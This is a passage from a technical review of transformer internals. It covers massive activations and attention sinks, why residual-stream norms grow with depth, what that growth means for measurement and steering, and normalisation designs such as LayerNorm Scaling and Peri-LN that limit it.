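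The two teams agree on layer 7 for Qwen3 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shi and colleagues give only layer 4, while Sun and colleagues list blocks in both layers 4 and 5. The discrepancy is larger for Llama 3.1 8B, where Shi and colleagues put the origin at layer 6, but Mao and colleagues found extreme values in the second layer of a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it. The teams may have used different criteria for calling a value massive.

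An experiment by Shi and colleagues also weakens the claim that massive activations have a single source. When they removed the feed-forward network from the critical layer of Qwen3-4B, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers, although they faded later. When they removed only the normalisation before the network, the massive activations persisted but were much smaller.

They also report that the first token produces massive activations again in the last two layers, but don't explain why. This may be the cancellation that Sun and colleagues describe, since a block must produce a value of similar size to cancel an extreme one.

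### Why does training produce them?

None of this explains why a model would learn to produce such values. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, first released in March 2026, propose that they regulate gradients. During training, a gradient indicates how a small change to each activation would affect the model's error. Gradients flow backward along the same paths that carry information forward. If token t gives a share a_t of its attention to the first token, and g_t is the gradient at token t's attention output, then the gradient that reaches the first token's value vector (the vector that other tokens copy from it) is

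a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_T g_T

An attention sink receives a large share of attention from many tokens, so their gradients add up there. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. A large norm counteracts this because RMSNorm divides by the size of its input, which makes the gradient passing back through it roughly proportional to 1/‖h‖. If the norm is 100 times larger, that gradient falls to about 1% of what it would have been.

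Attention sinks tend to have short value vectors, so to test the idea, Chen and colleagues trained models with an extra function that weakens the gradients through such vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to the average fell from about 40 to 5.6. The first token's norm also fell clearly, while the attention sinks remained. Because the function also changes the forward computation, they trained a control model in which it affected only the gradients. The norm fell by a similar amount, which is strong evidence that gradients help to cause massive activations. However, the largest model they trained had only 1 billion parameters, and they do not rule out contributions from the data or the optimizer.

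The gradient account is compatible with the mechanism from Sun and colleagues, but not entirely with their view of its purpose. They take the value of 92 in the table as confirmation that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention weights. The value also fits the gradient account, because the variant that produced it stops normalising the input to the value vectors as well, so a large norm could no longer weaken the gradients there.

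McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed up the gradient account and found that the norm of the whole token matters more than any single entry. When they removed large entries one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square of the activation stayed nearly constant. They also found that the peak size of a massive activation varies roughly as 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Quadrupling the weight decay would therefore roughly halve the peak, which agrees in direction with the jump that Sun and colleagues saw without weight decay.

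Chance seems to determine which entries become extreme. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The versions had none of their three largest entries in common. In one version, the three largest entries made up 55% of the sink token's squared norm early in training and 99% by the end.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link massive activations to adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. Their account does not depend on attention. They found massive activations in several other kinds of neural network trained on simple tasks, and if these are the same phenomenon as in language models, gradients from attention sinks cannot be the only cause. In language models,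 massive activations and robustness rose together during training, but this does not show which one produces the other.

### The effect on averages

One such token can dominate a layer's statistics. Suppose 99 tokens have norm 1 and one has norm 50. The mean is (99 + 50)/100 = 1.49. The mean of the squared norms is (99 + 2,500)/100 = 25.99, so the variance is 25.99 − 1.49² ≈ 23.77 and the standard deviation is about 4.88. The CV is 4.88/1.49, or about 327%, but it would be zero without the outlier.

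More generally, if one of n tokens has a norm R times that of the others, which are all equal, then

CV = (R − 1)√(n − 1) / (n − 1 + R)

The CV depends on the number of tokens as well as the size of the outlier. With R = 50, it is 249% for a text of 10 tokens, 327% for 100 and 148% for 1,000. Two researchers could therefore get very different CVs from the same model by using prompts of different lengths. The pooled CVs of 126–479% for Llama and Qwen prompts are also less informative because they combine the size of the outliers with their frequency.

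The mean norm is also a poor basis for setting steering strength. Suppose a researcher wants a relative strength of 0.5 and makes the steering vector half as long as the mean norm. In the example, the vector's length is 0.745, so its relative strength is 0.745 for the ordinary tokens and 0.015 for the outlier. If the outlier's norm were 1,000, the mean would be 10.99 and the relative strength for ordinary tokens would be about 5.5, eleven times the intended value. The median norm is 1 in both cases, so using it instead gives the intended strength for ordinary tokens.

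### What to exclude or report separately

A measurement of how similar norms are should leave out the first token and report its norm separately at each layer. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) does this for value vectors, calculating the coefficient of variation without the first token and treating the sink separately. Dalili and colleagues avoided including the first token by measuring only the last token of each text. Measurements of growth with depth should also separate the first token, because its norm can change across layers differently from other tokens' norms, as it does in GPT-2 XL.

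Leaving out the first position does not always remove every outlier, because full stops and line breaks can also have extreme norms, and McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varied between training runs. Checking each layer for outliers is safer, for example by flagging every token whose norm is more than ten times the median. A fixed threshold on raw values would work less well, since small models show the same pattern at lower values. The researcher should also report how many tokens the rule removed, because a strict rule could hide real variation in a model like Gemma-2-9B-it, where norms vary widely even among last prompt tokens.

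For steering, a researcher can base the vector's length on the median norm of ordinary tokens at the chosen layer, or scale it to each token's own norm, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Scaling per token gives every token the same relative strength, including the first token if the method steers the prompt. In the example, a relative strength of 0.5 would add a vector of length 25 to the first token, enough to change its direction substantially, while a vector of length 0.5 would barely affect it.

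Changing the first token's activation may be risky because so many later tokens attend to it. Shi and colleagues set the largest entries of this activation to zero before the attention sublayers in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 87% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing these entries is a much harsher change than adding a steering vector, but the result justifies excluding outlier tokens from steering by default and testing separately what happens when they are included.

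## How fast do norms grow with depth, and why?

Norms grow with depth in most of the models that researchers have measured, but at very different rates. In the older GPT-2 XL, the typical norm rises by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. In recent Llama and Qwen models, the average increase is roughly 13–21% per layer. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, norms fall in the late layers. The immediate cause of growth is that later layers add longer vectors, apparently mainly because of their learned parameters. It is less clear why training produces such parameters.

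### The first measurements

The first systematic measurements date from 2023. Researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, on dozens of short texts, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble GPT-2's training data. At each layer, they recorded the activation norm of every token except the first. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer. Over those 36 layers, it increased by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶).

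Other models in the same survey had different curves. In the smallest GPT-2 models, norms grew faster than exponentially, so the percentage increase per layer rose with depth. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the entries (proportional to the norm when the entries average zero) went from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the twelfth, an average increase of about 21% per layer. Norms grew steadily in Meta's OPT models. In some of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models, however, norms fell in the later layers, which surprised the survey's researchers.

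The first token follows a curve of its own. In GPT-2 XL its norm shoots up in the early layers, levels off far above the others and falls after about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill unused positions in a batch of texts, do much the same. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) gives figures for the first token in Llama-3.2-3B, with layers counted from 0:

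| Point in the model | Norm of the first token |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.1 |
| Layer 0 | 19.9 |
| Layer 5 | 593.7 |
| Layer 20 | 594.6 |
| Layer 27 (the last) | 248.0 |

If the first token's norm plateaus while the other tokens' norms keep growing, the ratio of the first token's norm to theirs shrinks with depth. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that this ratio peaks at about 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 2. The plateau is not universal. Shi and colleagues found that the outlier token's norm keeps rising after its initial jump in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, while in Qwen3 it peaks sharply at the layer of the jump.

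### Growth in recent models

Norms grow much faster with depth in newer models than in GPT-2 XL. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a paper on how models represent time, compares norms in the first and last layers of several model families. The last column of the table gives the constant percentage growth per layer that would produce each overall growth factor.

| Model | Layers | Growth from first to last layer | Equivalent rate per layer |
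|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 192× | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 90× | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 139× | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 136× | 17% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 7× | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 5× | 7% |

Norms rose at every step in all of these models. Even Gemma and Pythia, which the paper describes as barely moving, have rates above the 4.5% of GPT-2 XL. The paper concludes that the growth factor depends on architecture and not on size, because the smallest Qwen model has the largest factor. That may be right, but the placement of the normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia is pre-norm, like Llama and Qwen, yet its factor is close to that of Gemma, which uses sandwich norm.

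These figures are for concept centroids, each the average of many activations. When activations point in different directions, their centroid has a smaller norm than they do on average. If their directions became more similar with depth, centroid norms would grow faster than the norms of individual activations, and the table would overstate the growth.

A growth factor also depends heavily on the starting norm. The centroid norms of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B grow by nearly the same factor, but Llama's go from 0.7 to 93 and Qwen's from 10.5 to 1,453. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) shows the same effect in a study of arithmetic. Over the five layers it examined, the mean norm grew 8.8-fold in a Llama model but only 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 3.7-fold in Pythia. Llama's factor is larger partly because its norms start so small. At every one of those layers, norms in GPT-J and Pythia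 were 5 to 20 times as large as in Llama.

In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, Shin (2026) measured individual activations, which avoids the problem with averages. He recorded the norm of the last token's activation for each of 36 prompts, at five depths in each of three models. One of the models, EXAONE, is from the South Korean company LG. The table gives medians, except in the embedding column, which gives an upper limit for all tokens.

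| Model | Embedding | Intermediate layer | Deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | below 1.11 | 40.8 (layer 7) | 547.3 (layer 28) |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | below 1.11 | 19.0 (layer 24) | about 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | below 1.11 | 28.1 (layer 24) | about 74 |

In Qwen2.5, the norm rises at least 37-fold over the first seven layers, or about 67% per layer, and then by 13% per layer over the remaining 21. Llama's norm grows more evenly, by at least 14% per layer up to layer 24 and at least 13% per layer after that. Because the norms were measured at so few depths, growth could differ greatly between neighbouring layers.

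### Is the growth exponential?

Norms grow by a roughly constant percentage per layer in the middle of GPT-2 XL, but not in several other models. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers change it little, according to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, norms were relatively stable through the first three-quarters of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter.

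The Qwen3 pattern is partly due to plotting exponential growth on a linear axis. In a 36-layer model whose norm grows by 15% per layer, the last nine layers add 72% of the final norm. A logarithmic plot would show whether the percentage growth per layer also increases near the end.

Per-layer growth rates can be even more misleading. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. If Qwen3-8B grew by 32.6% in every layer, its norm would increase more than 19,000-fold from the first layer to the last. The 1.326 must therefore come from a stretch of unusually fast growth. Across all the layers the paper analysed, norms grew only 4.4-fold in Qwen3, 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and 1.5-fold in Gemma.

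Dhor and Chen also fitted a linear model of how activations change from one layer to the next, to check whether it would recover the growth rate without being given it. The fitted growth factors were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, within a few percent of the measured ones. The agreement looks weaker when stated as percentage growth per layer, which for Gemma is 10.7% in the fitted model and 7.7% as measured. The growth is regular enough for a simple model to capture, but this does not establish that the rate is constant through the network.

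### What kind of writes would produce these curves?

Let h be a token's activation and u the vector that a layer adds to it. The new squared norm is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so a write perpendicular to the stream (h·u = 0) lengthens it. A write that points partly along the stream lengthens it more, and only one that points far enough against the stream can shorten it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so random writes would make the norm grow. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses this argument to explain why addition alone biases the norm toward growth.

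How fast the norm grows depends on the length and direction of the writes. Suppose the stream starts with norm 1.

- If every write has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream, each adds 1 to the squared norm. After L writes the norm is √(1 + L).
- If every write has length 1 and points along the stream, the norm is 1 + L.
- If every write has a fixed length relative to the current stream, and a fixed angle to it, each multiplies the norm by the same factor g. After L writes the norm is g^L.

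| Number of writes | Perpendicular, length 1 | Aligned, length 1 | Proportional, g = 1.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 51 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 14.2 | 201 | 6,700 |

The exponential curve starts slowest and ends far above the others. But over a few dozen layers, the growth rate per layer distinguishes the three cases better than the total growth does. If each layer added a perpendicular write of length 1, the growth rate would fall from 9.5% at layer 5 to 1.2% at layer 41. If the writes were aligned with the stream instead, it would fall from 20% to 2.4%. In GPT-2 XL it stays near 4.5% throughout, so the writes must get longer as the stream's norm grows.

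*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes exponential growth to the additive design of the residual stream. The derivation also assumes that each layer's write, the vector it adds to the stream, grows in proportion to the stream's norm, and this assumption needs explaining. Figliolia and Millidge built it into a model by multiplying each write by the stream's current norm. The norm then grew exponentially and training became highly unstable, because early in training a layer's write tends to point in nearly the same direction as its input.

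The formula also shows how long the writes must be. Let r be the length of a layer's write divided by the norm of the stream, and θ the angle between them. Dividing the formula by ‖h‖² gives

g² = 1 + 2r cos θ + r²

For growth of 4.5%, g² is 1.092. A perpendicular write must then be about 30% as long as the stream (r = √0.092 ≈ 0.30), while a fully aligned write needs to be only 4.5% as long. Even modest alignment greatly reduces the required length, to 22% of the stream's length when cos θ = 0.1 and 8.5% when cos θ = 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the measured writes were too short to produce the growth if they were perpendicular and too long if they were fully aligned, so they must point partly along the stream.

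Faster growth requires much longer writes. At the 17% growth per layer implied for Llama-3.1-8B, a perpendicular write would have to be about 61% as long as the stream. It would turn the activation by about 31°, compared with 17° at 4.5% growth. A perpendicular write that turns the activation by 10° adds only 1.5% to its norm. This fits the middle layers of Pythia-410m, where *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found small turns and little change in norm.

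### Why do later layers write more?

Longer writes are puzzling in a pre-norm model because normalisation gives every sublayer an input of the same size, whatever the norm of the stream. Without normalisation, attention output would be linear in the stream once the attention weights were fixed. Doubling the norm of the stream would then double the norm of the write, and the longer writes would in turn make the stream grow faster.

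With inputs of fixed size and weights of limited size, each write has some maximum length M, so after n writes the norm is at most its starting value plus nM. Exponential growth therefore cannot continue indefinitely if all layers have similar parameters. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves a looser upper bound that rises exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on weight decay, but this bound does not imply that norms actually grow exponentially.

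The 2023 researchers considered two explanations. The first is that later layers have larger parameters, or parameters arranged so that they produce outputs with larger norms from inputs of the same norm. The growth would then come from the parameters, regardless of what the residual stream contains.

The second is that some property of the activation survives normalisation and lengthens the write. Their candidate was the number of features, meaning distinct pieces of information, that an activation contains. A small example based on theirs shows how this could work. Take two inputs of length 1, x = (−½, ½, −½, ½) and y = (−½, ½, ½, ½), and two detectors that look for different patterns:

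- Detector A computes 100 × (−1, 1, −1, 1) · input, which is 200 for x and 100 for y.
- Detector B computes 100 × (−1, 0, 1, 0) · input, which is 0 for x and 100 for y.

A sigmoid function then maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The outputs are about (1, 0.5) for x and (1, 1) for y, with norms of 1.12 and 1.41. The inputs have the same norm, but y produces a larger output because it matches both patterns. If activations gained features as they moved through the model, writes could get larger even with identical weights in every layer.

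### Testing the two explanations in GPT-2 XL

To separate these explanations, the researchers looked for growth that did not depend on the actual contents of the stream. They began with attention. Each of the 25 attention heads in a layer has a matrix W that determines what it writes, given the tokens it attends to. They measured the size of W by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is a sensible measure because it gives the typical output length for a random input. If the entries of x are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

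average of ‖Wx‖² = sum of all squared entries of W

The matrices grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the attention writes. This supports the first explanation, but the sizes did not match. The summed outputs of all 25 heads for a random input were about five times as long as a real attention write, though this sum left out the attention weights and used a random vector instead of real activations. The real attention writes also began to grow more slowly than the residual stream at around layer 30.

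Feed-forward networks are not linear, so no single matrix describes them. The researchers instead gave every network random inputs of the same size and measured the outputs. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the expected 4.5% per layer. The inputs were unrelated to the residual stream, so the growth must have come from the networks themselves. If the outputs had not grown, the result would have been harder to interpret, because a network might respond differently to real activations than to noise.

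But no component of the feed-forward weights grew at the expected rate when the researchers measured each one separately. Instead, the fraction of the feed-forward network's internal units that were active rose exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20. This happened with random inputs too, so it is also a property of the layers. If active units contribute independently, the length of a write grows as the square root of their number, so for writes to get 4.5% longer with each layer, each layer needs about 9% more active units than the one before.

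The experiment leaves some room for the second explanation, because it shows that the length of a write depends on the direction of the input, as that explanation requires. Random inputs activated about four times as many units as real ones and produced longer outputs, although both had the same norm. But nobody has shown that real activations change with depth in the way that would make writes longer. A more direct test would feed normalised activations from one layer to the sublayers of every other layer and compare the outputs with the real writes.

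### Evidence on weights from other models

*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) indirectly supports the idea that growth is built into the layers. It reports that average weight norms tend to increase with depth in six open mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The support is indirect because the average includes matrices that only determine where attention goes, and enlarging those need not make the writes longer. Older, more specific measurements show that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth, while several of those that read from it stay about the same size.

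The learned gains of the normalisation step may also make norms grow with depth. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and tracked the norm at the input of each layer. By the end, deeper layers had larger input norms. They suggest that the gains are responsible, because weight decay restrains the weight matrices. However, they found only a slight correlation between the size of the gains and the norm of the stream, which is not enough to establish the gains as the main cause.

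The GPT-2 XL results do not settle this either, because the software used for the analysis multiplies the gains into the weight matrices that follow them, which makes larger gains indistinguishable from larger weights. The model computes the same thing in both cases, but the difference matters for training. Researchers often exempt gains from weight decay, and training could then increase the model's writes through the gains without the usual penalty.

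### Is old content easier to overshadow than to erase?

The tests above concern how the norm grows, but not why training would favour growth. The 2023 researchers proposed that growth helps the model get rid of old information. Suppose an early layer has written a vector v that is no longer useful. A later layer could erase it by writing −v, but this requires the length of v in the stream, and the layer receives only a rescaled copy. It may be easier to leave v in place and make all new writes longer, so that v becomes a shrinking part of the total.

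When the stream's norm grows by 4.5% per layer, a vector that starts at 5% of the norm makes up 1.3% of it after 30 layers. Its share halves about every 16 layers. At 17% growth per layer, it would halve every four to five layers. Everything in the stream fades at the same rate, including useful information, so the model would have to write that information again, or amplify it, to keep it available to much later layers.

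The researchers offered this as a guess, and its central premise is weaker than it appears. Let c be the length of v in the stream and N the average norm in that layer. A sublayer that assumes every token has norm N will write −v multiplied by N/‖h‖. What remains is

c × (1 − N/‖h‖)

For a token whose norm is 8% above the average, this leaves 7% of the original vector. For a token 8% below, the layer overshoots and leaves 9% with the opposite sign. The norms of ordinary tokens vary by about 8% in most Llama and Qwen models, so a layer could remove more than 90% of an unwanted vector without adjusting for each token's exact norm. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also found activations concentrated in a thin shell across eighteen models from six families.

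Erasing a vector would be much harder with the wide spread of norms that Aparin and Gaintseva found in Gemma-2-9B-it. A token one standard deviation above the mean would keep about a third of the vector, and a token one standard deviation below would end up with a reversed vector slightly longer than the original. Norms grow by a factor of 5 in Gemma-2-2B and 136 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is evidence against overshadowing being a response to unpredictable norms, because Gemma should then rely on it more than Llama does. This evidence is only suggestive, since the spread and the growth factor come from different Gemma models and Gemma's extra normalisation may limit growth for other reasons.

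A later layer may be able to cancel a vector v without using the norm of the residual stream. If an early layer always writes v with the same length, a later layer that detects v can learn to write exactly −v. The norm matters only when the length of the earlier vector varies in a way that the later layer cannot compute.

### Evidence that models do erase

Falling norms are the clearest evidence that at least some models can erase part of the stream. By the formula above, a write shortens the stream only if cos θ < −r/2, so it must point partly against the existing stream. Late layers therefore cancel part of the stream in the GPT-Neo and Pythia models whose norms decline. The 2023 researchers recognised this and suggested that these models had learned to predict the scale that normalisation removes.

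In the available cases, weight decay does not explain why norms grow with depth in some models and decline in others. Weight decay penalises the large weights that long writes require, so stronger decay should limit growth. But OPT and GPT-Neo both had a weight decay of 0.1, and norms grew steadily in OPT while declining in some GPT-Neo models. Norms also declined in some Pythia models, despite a weight decay of only 0.01. These families differ in other ways too, so a controlled comparison could still reveal an effect.

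Late blocks also erase massive activations, by adding values of opposite sign. The overshadowing hypothesis is consistent with this if it applies only to content whose size is hard to predict. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, the norm of the first token in Llama-3.2-3B was identical across eight prompts that began with the same special token. That token's activation is the same in every text, so a late layer can learn exactly what to subtract. The same reasoning applies to the falling norm of the first token in GPT-2 XL, but less easily to ordinary tokens in the models with declining norms, because those tokens' activations depend on context.

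### What happens when layers see only recent writes?

If old content fades, later layers should work without it. A follow-up experiment tested this in GPT-2 XL by limiting each sublayer's input to what recent layers had written to the stream. The researcher varied the number of recent layers and measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The model's effective layer horizon is the smallest number of recent layers that leaves its performance essentially unchanged.

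With the shortest limits, the loss was almost 9 (a perplexity of roughly 8,000), compared with 3.14 (a perplexity of 23) for the unmodified model. The loss fell most steeply as the limit rose from about 10 to 25 layers, then approached its normal value. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, appeared too shallow to have an effective horizon.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. In a 48-layer model, a limit of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 or so layers, because no earlier writes are old enough to be removed. A longer limit affects fewer layers and removes less from each, so the loss would fall as the limit increased even if old and recent writes were equally important. Applying every limit only to the layers after the 25th would remove this problem.

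The growth rate also seems too low to explain a horizon of about 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, what a layer writes to the stream still has a third of its original share 25 layers later. If later layers don't need it, this is probably because the layers in between have already read the information and rewritten it in another form. That could happen even if norms didn't grow.

The experiment also does not distinguish overshadowing from erasing. If a later layer had cancelled an old vector v by writing −v, removing the old write would leave −v in the stream. The removal also changes the norm of the stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Both effects could contribute to the high loss at short limits.

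### Growth as a side effect of staying influential

Norms could also grow even if the model discards nothing, because a longer stream is harder to change. Franke and colleagues point out that after L independent writes of length 1, the stream has a norm of about √L, so the next layer must write a vector of about that length to overwrite it. Figliolia and Millidge similarly argue that turning a longer stream by the same angle takes a longer write. If training rewards each layer for having an effect, later layers will learn to write longer vectors, which will lengthen the stream for the layers after them.

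This account explains why the norm grows at a steady rate in GPT-2 XL. If each layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and turns the stream by the same angle, the norm grows by the same percentage at every layer. The account is also consistent with models like Pythia-410m, whose middle layers turn the stream only slightly and hardly change its norm. Figliolia and Millidge add that weight decay works against the growth, and that a layer can match the size of its output only to the average norm of the tokens it receives.

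Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by training a pre-norm model in which every sublayer also receives the norm of the stream as an input. This would make erasing easier, so growth should slow if overshadowing is its main cause. If the norm grows because layers need larger outputs to keep their influence, growth should continue, because the extra input does not make it easier to change the direction of a long stream.

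## Is the growth harmful, and what happens in models built to limit it?

A large norm does not seem to be harmful in itself. Growth could do harm indirectly if what late layers add to the stream becomes too small, relative to the stream, to change it much. Late layers change the stream less in many pre-norm models, but researchers disagree about whether this means those layers are wasted. Several designs that limit growth predict text better than ordinary pre-norm models, but so does one that increases growth.

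Growth may be harmful because a write of a given length changes the direction of a longer stream less. A perpendicular write of length 10 turns a stream of norm 20 by about 27°, but a stream of norm 200 by only about 3°. Late layers can compensate with longer writes, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. If the writes don't grow as fast as the stream, late layers use as much computation as early layers but contribute less.

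### How much do late layers contribute?

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they divided the norm of its combined attention and MLP output by the norm of the residual stream entering it. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

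Growth alone does not easily explain such a sudden drop, since a steadily growing stream should weaken the layers' effect gradually. The cosine between the writes and the stream changed at the same point. Layers in most of the first half wrote partly against the stream, which erases some of its content, while those in the second half wrote partly along it, which strengthens what is already there. The layers' function therefore seems to change at mid-depth. The part of a write that points along the stream does not change the stream's direction, so the second half turns the stream even less than the ratio suggests.

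The team then skipped one layer at a time and compared the writes of all later layers with those from a normal run. The later writes changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a second-half layer only for the earlier tokens of a text had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, unless the layer was one of a few at the very top.

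But second-half layers mattered about as much as first-half layers for the prediction at the current token. They help predict the next word and produce little that other layers or later tokens use.

### The "Curse of Depth"

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the growth itself for how little the deep layers contribute. They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For many layers beyond the 18th, the removal barely lowered the scores. In the last third of Llama 2 13B, the direction of the residual stream hardly changed from layer to layer.

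Their explanation starts from how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. For a pre-norm sublayer, this derivative has the form

∂h′/∂h = I + (a term proportional to 1/σ)

where I is the identity matrix and σ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. The second term contains 1/σ because normalisation divides by σ. As the stream grows, the term shrinks and the sublayer passes changes in its input through almost unaltered. If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the combined derivative of all the layers stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has.

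This argument has two gaps. First, the theory only shows that the variance grows somewhere between linearly and exponentially, so it does not establish the exponential case. Second, a layer whose derivative is close to I can still change the activations substantially. A layer that added the same long vector to every token's activation would have a derivative of exactly I, but it could greatly change the direction of every activation.

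Sun, Song and colleagues provided better evidence by training two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in the placement of the normalisation. Removing late layers badly damaged the post-norm model but hardly affected the pre-norm model, so the placement affects which layers matter. It is less clear that the pre-norm model's late layers were wasted, because at this size it had slightly better perplexity than the post-norm model (26.73 against 26.95).

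*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in pre-norm models, from 12 to 32. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective. This fits the claim that growing variance makes layers less effective, but adding layers could cause both changes independently.

### Do late layers only need to make small changes?

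Another possible reason late layers change the stream little is that little remains to be done. Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at intermediate layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, these predictions moved rapidly toward the final one. The second half seems to refine a rough prediction, which may need only small adjustments.

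*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests that many layers perform nearly the same function and that their errors average out. That would also explain the pruning results, because removing one of twenty similar layers barely changes their average, even if removing all twenty would severely damage the model.

The two readings are compatible. Csordás and colleagues accept that late layers refine predictions, but still conclude that current models underuse the second half of their layers. Several teams have built models that help test whether another design would use those layers better.

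### LayerNorm Scaling: smaller inputs for later layers

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ:

h′ = h + f(Norm(h)/√ℓ)

Layer 16 therefore receives an input a quarter of the usual size and will tend to write a shorter vector. Late layers' writes are supposedly too short already, so this remedy can strengthen those layers only if the stream shrinks by more than their writes do.

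In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance at the last layer was about 25 after training, compared with 175 in the ordinary model. That makes the norm about 2.6 times smaller. Perplexity improved at every size they tested:

| Parameters | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

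In a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, which lowers perplexity from 14.7 to 12.2. Removing late layers from the 130-million-parameter model also did more damage than before, so those layers had become more important.

But the same paper contains evidence that much of the improvement comes from something other than limiting the growth. Scaled initialisation is an older technique that starts some weight matrices at smaller values without otherwise changing training. With it, the last layer's variance still grew about as high as in the ordinary model. Yet it lowered perplexity to 26.04 at 130 million parameters and to 20.98 at 250 million, achieving 71% and 60% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling. At 1 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling remained clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.28 against 19.30.

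Two further techniques, LayerScale and SkipInit, multiply each write by learned numbers, so late layers can lengthen their writes without larger values in their weight matrices. Perplexity at 130 million parameters still worsened, to 27.93 with LayerScale and 27.41 with SkipInit, which is some evidence that short writes are not the main problem. The test is not decisive, because both techniques start the multipliers at small values, which may slow learning.

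Other teams have also questioned whether LayerNorm Scaling works as intended. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible improvement in the use of late layers and reported that the method concentrated computation in earlier ones. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that a model's learned gains largely undo the 1/√ℓ factor.

### Peri-LN: writes of controlled length

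Peri-LN, the sandwich norm used in Gemma 2, limits the writes by normalising them before the model adds them to the stream. If the writes are unrelated to the stream, the stream's variance grows linearly with depth. Kim and colleagues found that variance in pre-norm models also grows roughly linearly with depth before training, but that the growth becomes exponential as training proceeds. The variance stayed much lower in Peri-LN models.

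Models of three sizes were trained on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds per design. Peri-LN lowered the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 at 400 million parameters, from 3.29 to 3.18 at 1.5 billion, and from 3.20 to 3.11 at 3.2 billion.

In one variant, Kim and colleagues fixed the gains of the output normalisation at 1. Every write then has the same length, so later writes must have less influence as the stream grows. If the writes are perpendicular and the embedding is negligible, the fifth write turns the stream by about 27° and the fiftieth by about 8°. This model still had a lower loss than the pre-norm model, and learned gains improved it only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on late writes growing with the stream.

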